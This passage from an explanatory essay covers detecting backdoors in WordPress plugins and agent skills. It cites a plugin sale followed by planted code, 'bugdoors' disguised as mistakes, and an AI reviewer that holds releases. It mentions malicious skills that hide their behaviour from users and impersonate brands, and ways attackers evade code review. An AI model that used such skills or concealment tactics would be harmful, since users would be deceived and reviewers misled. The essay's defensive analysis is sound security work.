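| When it appeared, and what else changed | Release histories and sales records | Backdoors in 30 plugins after a sale | A new owner adding shared code |

Software that does something other than what it claims often also hides what it does. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found a malicious skill that presented itself as a calculator. It also traced 54.1% of the malicious skills it confirmed to one operator, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands. An agent that examined each skill separately would miss that connection.

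Evidence outside the code mattered in another WordPress case. According to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*, a buyer paid a six-figure sum for a group of plugins in early 2025. That August, an update added 191 lines of code under a note that mentioned only a compatibility check with the latest WordPress. The backdoor stayed dormant for eight months, until April 2026. WordPress.org closed 31 plugins, according to anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*.

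That backdoor used unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds data from text that an attacker may have altered. Developers often make this error by accident, so an agent that saw only the faulty lines might have reported an ordinary bug. The misleading update note, the recent sale and the backdoors in the other plugins make an accident very hard to believe. An agent with web access could have found some of this evidence, because the marketplace that handled the sale had published a case study about it.

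A backdoor can be added when software is packaged, even if the developers' own code is clean. In the attack on ShapedPlugin's paid plugins, which stole logins and authenticator secrets, CyberInsider reports that four files had changed within two hours. Wordfence took this as a sign that someone had broken into the system that packages the plugins for download. An agent reading only the code that went into that system might have found nothing wrong.

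Some researchers already combine these kinds of evidence. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) screened 5,551 browser extensions using their descriptions, age, network traffic and any code they downloaded after installation. People then reviewed the suspicious ones.

### When a backdoor looks like a bug

A careful attacker could avoid leaving most of these signs. Suppose the page that shows patients' notes in the booking plugin lacks the permission check that every similar page has. A developer could have forgotten the check, or a saboteur could have left it out on purpose. The code would be the same either way, and it would contain no secret string and send nothing to an outside server.

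GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) calls these disguised backdoors "bugdoors" and says a good one can be indistinguishable from an ordinary programming mistake. A human expert with only the code would therefore have as much trouble as an agent in telling them apart. The report advises looking for other signs, above all whether somebody gained access to the project by hijacking an account.

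Lily probably wouldn't detect the missing permission check either. The page reads the same records from the database whether the visitor is a receptionist or a stranger, so its requests to the operating system wouldn't look unusual. Kokkonis and colleagues mention an earlier method for detecting backdoors from records of who changed what and when, but say it still raises many false alarms.

A planted bug may be hard to disguise perfectly. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) proposed filling programs with harmless bugs to waste attackers' time. The researchers believed they could make these bugs look natural, but they didn't yet understand what makes a bug look realistic. However, their method had to produce bugs automatically, while a saboteur needs only one and could copy a mistake that a real developer once made.

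Without other evidence, a mistake is usually the better guess. In a sample of 521 security advisories, GitHub found that 17% were about openly malicious behaviour, mostly in packages that few people used. Such behaviour accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts it sent to developers. Neither figure can show how common backdoors disguised as mistakes are, because a successful one would be counted as a mistake.

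Experts can disagree even about openly suspicious code. Yang and colleagues rechecked 350 skills from public hubs that earlier datasets had labelled malicious. They agreed that 243 were malicious and reclassified 53 as harmless. The other 54 were either risky but well-intentioned or impossible to judge reliably. The researchers left these out of their tests because the detectors had no such categories, so the detection rates above exclude many of the cases where intent was hardest to judge.

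### Does a defender need to know?

A defender can stop a dangerous update from spreading without knowing why somebody wrote it. *Protect The Shire* (2026) announced in June that WordPress.org would hold each new plugin release for up to 24 hours before distributing it, so that people and an AI reviewer could look at the changes. Patchstack's measurements showed that the delay had dropped to less than seven hours by mid-July. Even so, WordPress.org closed the video plugin about four hours before the hold would have ended.

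WordPress.org's AI review had also given the July backdoor a high score, but at the time a person still had to stop the release. A high score now blocks a release automatically, according to *Automated security review for plugin releases*. The announcement says the score "measures risk, not intent", so an accidental vulnerability can score as high as malware.

The reviewer therefore doesn't have to accuse anyone. *Automated Security Review*, the guide for plugin authors, says a block doesn't mean that WordPress.org suspects them of distributing malware. The plugin stays in the directory, its users keep the previous version, and the author can publish a corrected one. WordPress.org handles the closure of a whole plugin separately.

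Intent matters more when deciding how to respond to a finding. WordPress.org emails the findings to everyone who can change the plugin's code, which helps if one of them made a mistake. But if an attacker controls one of those accounts, the attacker may also learn from the email what to hide in the next attempt. In the July case, an updated record from Wordfence (2026) lists the backdoor in two versions, 10.8.7 and 10.8.8, with a fix in 10.9.0. Jonas said the intruder had set up an automatic connection on his GitHub account that may have been putting the malicious code back.

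Treating a case as an attack can also do harm. Jonas thanked Wordfence for catching the backdoor but objected to its advice that people delete his plugin, because WordPress.org had never sent the backdoored version to users automatically. Wordfence replied that some site owners might have installed it by hand or through another distributor. That was a fair reason for caution, but the advice also hurt a developer who was himself a victim.

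A defender can usually act on whether someone else might control the author's account, without settling whether the author meant harm. If that seems likely, the agent's report should go privately to whoever runs the plugin directory, with the evidence for and against an attack. The directory's staff can then stop the release and contact the author outside that account. If the hidden login turns out to be a forgotten testing aid, the author will have lost a few hours but won't have been publicly accused of a crime.
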